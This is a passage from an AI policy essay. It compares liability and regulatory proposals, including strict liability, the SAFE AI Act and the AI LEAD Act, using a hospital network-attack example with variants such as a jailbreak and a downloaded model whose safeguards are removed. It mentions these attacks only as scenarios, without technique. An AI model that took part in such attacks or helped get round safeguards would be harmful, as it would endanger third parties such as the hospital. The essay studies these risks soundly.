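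"No-fault" is a slightly misleading name. One reader notes that the term usually refers to a public compensation fund like New Zealand's, which pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. The essay also makes an exception when the model didn't know it was helping with a crime and couldn't have been expected to know. A developer would therefore probably escape liability in variant B, where the user lies convincingly, so the proposal still depends on fault, though the model's rather than the developer's. If courts applied the exception generously, a developer could benefit from a model that believed every story and asked no questions, and the incentive not to look would shift from the company's employees to its software.

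Readers of the essay also objected to its treatment of criminal liability. One compared it to treating a dog's owner as if he had bitten the victim himself. Civil strict liability would give the developer much the same financial incentive without treating it as if it had committed the harmful act. Florida's proposed law on AI companies raises the same difficulty if it does not require a mental element.

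The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill for strict liability. It argues that frontier AI development is as dangerous as blasting or storing explosives, that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a company's labs, and that developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller businesses. The argument about evidence is strong. The comparison with explosives works better for a model that could help make a biological weapon than for one that mainly writes ordinary software. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which is why the institute wants legislation.

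Three representatives in Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for "unintended actions" that their models take against third parties. How much the developer would owe the hospital depends on whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the developer would pay for everything, since it intended none of the attack. But the user intended the break-in, so if his intention counts, the developer would pay only for harm he hadn't asked for, such as the shutdown of a ward. This narrower reading would leave most deliberate misuse to existing law.

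The table applies these proposals to the hospital example and shows whether the developer that trained the model would pay.

| Proposal | A: plain request | B: lie | C: jailbreak | D: downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of bypassing safeguards | No | No | No | No |
| Strict liability for systemic risks | Only if the harm is systemic | Only if the harm is systemic | Only if the harm is systemic | Only if the harm is systemic |
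| Liability as if the deployer had acted | Yes | Probably not | Depends on what the model could recognise | No, the user pays |
| SAFE AI Act, if the developer's intention counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, if the user's intention counts | Only for unrequested harm | Only for unrequested harm | Only for unrequested harm | Unclear |

Other bills would change how injured people can sue. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for personal use. The user in variant D would therefore count as a developer, though collecting damages from him would be no easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's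 draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive has led to calls for a new one, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### Useful answers that people would lose

In a poll of American voters reported in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% said that companies should definitely or probably be liable when people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm. About three quarters wanted chatbots that give medical advice to be held to the same legal standards as licensed professionals. The questions were about people who act on bad advice, so the answers show less about what voters think of a user who sets out to commit a crime.

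The article supports liability, but not for every piece of bad medical advice. If companies had to pay for all of it, they would train their models to give no medical advice, and some people would miss an answer that would have sent them to an emergency room. In the model, b is the benefit of such answers. A developer usually can't charge a user the full value of advice that saved their life, but under strict liability it would pay in full for a fatal mistake.

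That objection is weaker for the hospital user's agent, because nobody's health depends on an agent attacking a network without proof of permission. It still applies to small organisations that use such agents to test their own defences. A rule limited to unauthorised attacks on other people's systems would harm the public far less than liability for advice in general.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher quoted in the same article, makes a different objection. He thinks the law should regulate the finished product and not the general technology, because a maker of electric motors can't guarantee that nobody will put one in a bomb. The article replies that companies make thousands of decisions about how a consumer model behaves. That reply is persuasive for a hosted agent, which is a finished product. Ng's comparison fits a downloadable model better, since other people may build on it in ways its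 developer never sees.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that American innovation has often depended on limits to liability, such as those for vaccines and rocket launches. It suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their business customers, in exchange for protection from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the hospital would have no part in the negotiations, and a criminal has no reason to bargain for his victim's benefit. One reader of the essay made a similar point about injured people who have no contract with the developer.

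### Open models

The publisher of an open-weight model gives up control of it on release and receives little of the value that other people get from it. Suppose publishing a model would benefit other people by $10 million, earn the publisher $1 million and cause $4 million of harm. If the publisher had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $3 million, so it would keep the model private and society would miss out on a net benefit of $7 million. If it paid for none, it would publish even if the harm were $15 million, which is more than the total benefit of $11 million.

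Liability for publishers is therefore imprecise. A negligence rule would do less damage if it depended on whether, before publishing, the developer tested the model for dangerous skills and removed any it could. *The Argument*'s article would allow an exception when a user retrains a model on his own computer to misuse it. That is reasonable if the developer couldn't have made the model safer, but too generous to the developer if the user needed only ten minutes to remove its safeguards.

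Some readers of the no-fault essay predicted that if whoever runs a model is liable, developers would release their weights openly to avoid liability for running the models themselves. The essay's author replied that business customers would rather pay for a hosted model and leave the risk with its developer. Both predictions could be right about different customers, since a hospital would probably pay to avoid the risk but someone planning an attack would not care about it.

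Safeguards on hosted models are also worth less when criminals can switch to other models. Suppose half of the harm that the safeguards prevent happens anyway because users move to downloadable models. Total social cost is still $20 million without safeguards, but it rises from $11 million to $17 million with basic ones and from $13 million to $21 million with strong ones. Strong safeguards are now slightly worse than none. A developer that pays for all the harm done with its own model would still choose them over none, because it doesn't pay for harm done with other developers' models. The further downloadable models lag behind hosted ones in capability, the smaller this effect will be.

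### Regulation as an alternative

A regulator could require basic safeguards instead of making the developer pay for harm. This would work even if the victims never sued, the user had no money or the company couldn't afford the damages. It could also require developers to review flagged accounts and test their models, so that a company gained nothing by staying ignorant.

Liability also depends on developers judging their own risks correctly. Suppose the developer in the example believes that misuse causes only a tenth of the harm it does. Even if it expects to pay for all of that harm, going without safeguards appears to cost it $2 million and basic safeguards $2.8 million, so it chooses none. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the companies most eager to release models may be those that have most underestimated the danger. They want both liability and regulation, but would choose regulation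 if they could have only one, partly because a minimum standard also applies to overconfident companies.

Regulators need to know c, h and b, but developers have most of that information. The public is likely to blame a regulator for allowing a disaster but seldom blames one for preventing useful work, so a regulator may require too much, for the same reason as a court. Or the industry may persuade it to require too little. Courts are slow, but a company can't lobby every judge and jury as easily as it can lobby one agency. Courts can also consider a new jailbreak before anyone has written a rule about it.

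Much depends on whether meeting the regulator's standard protects a developer from lawsuits. American courts normally treat compliance as evidence of care, not a complete defence. The Hyperdimensional essay suggests that developers might accept a central regulator in exchange for a safe harbour or firm limits on liability. Such protection does little harm if the standard is right, but if it is out of date, a developer could know that its safeguards no longer worked and still be safe from claims. That is a serious risk when attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

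Some recent proposals in Congress combine the two approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues consider its timetable the biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A hospital attacked before then would still have to rely mainly on state tort law.
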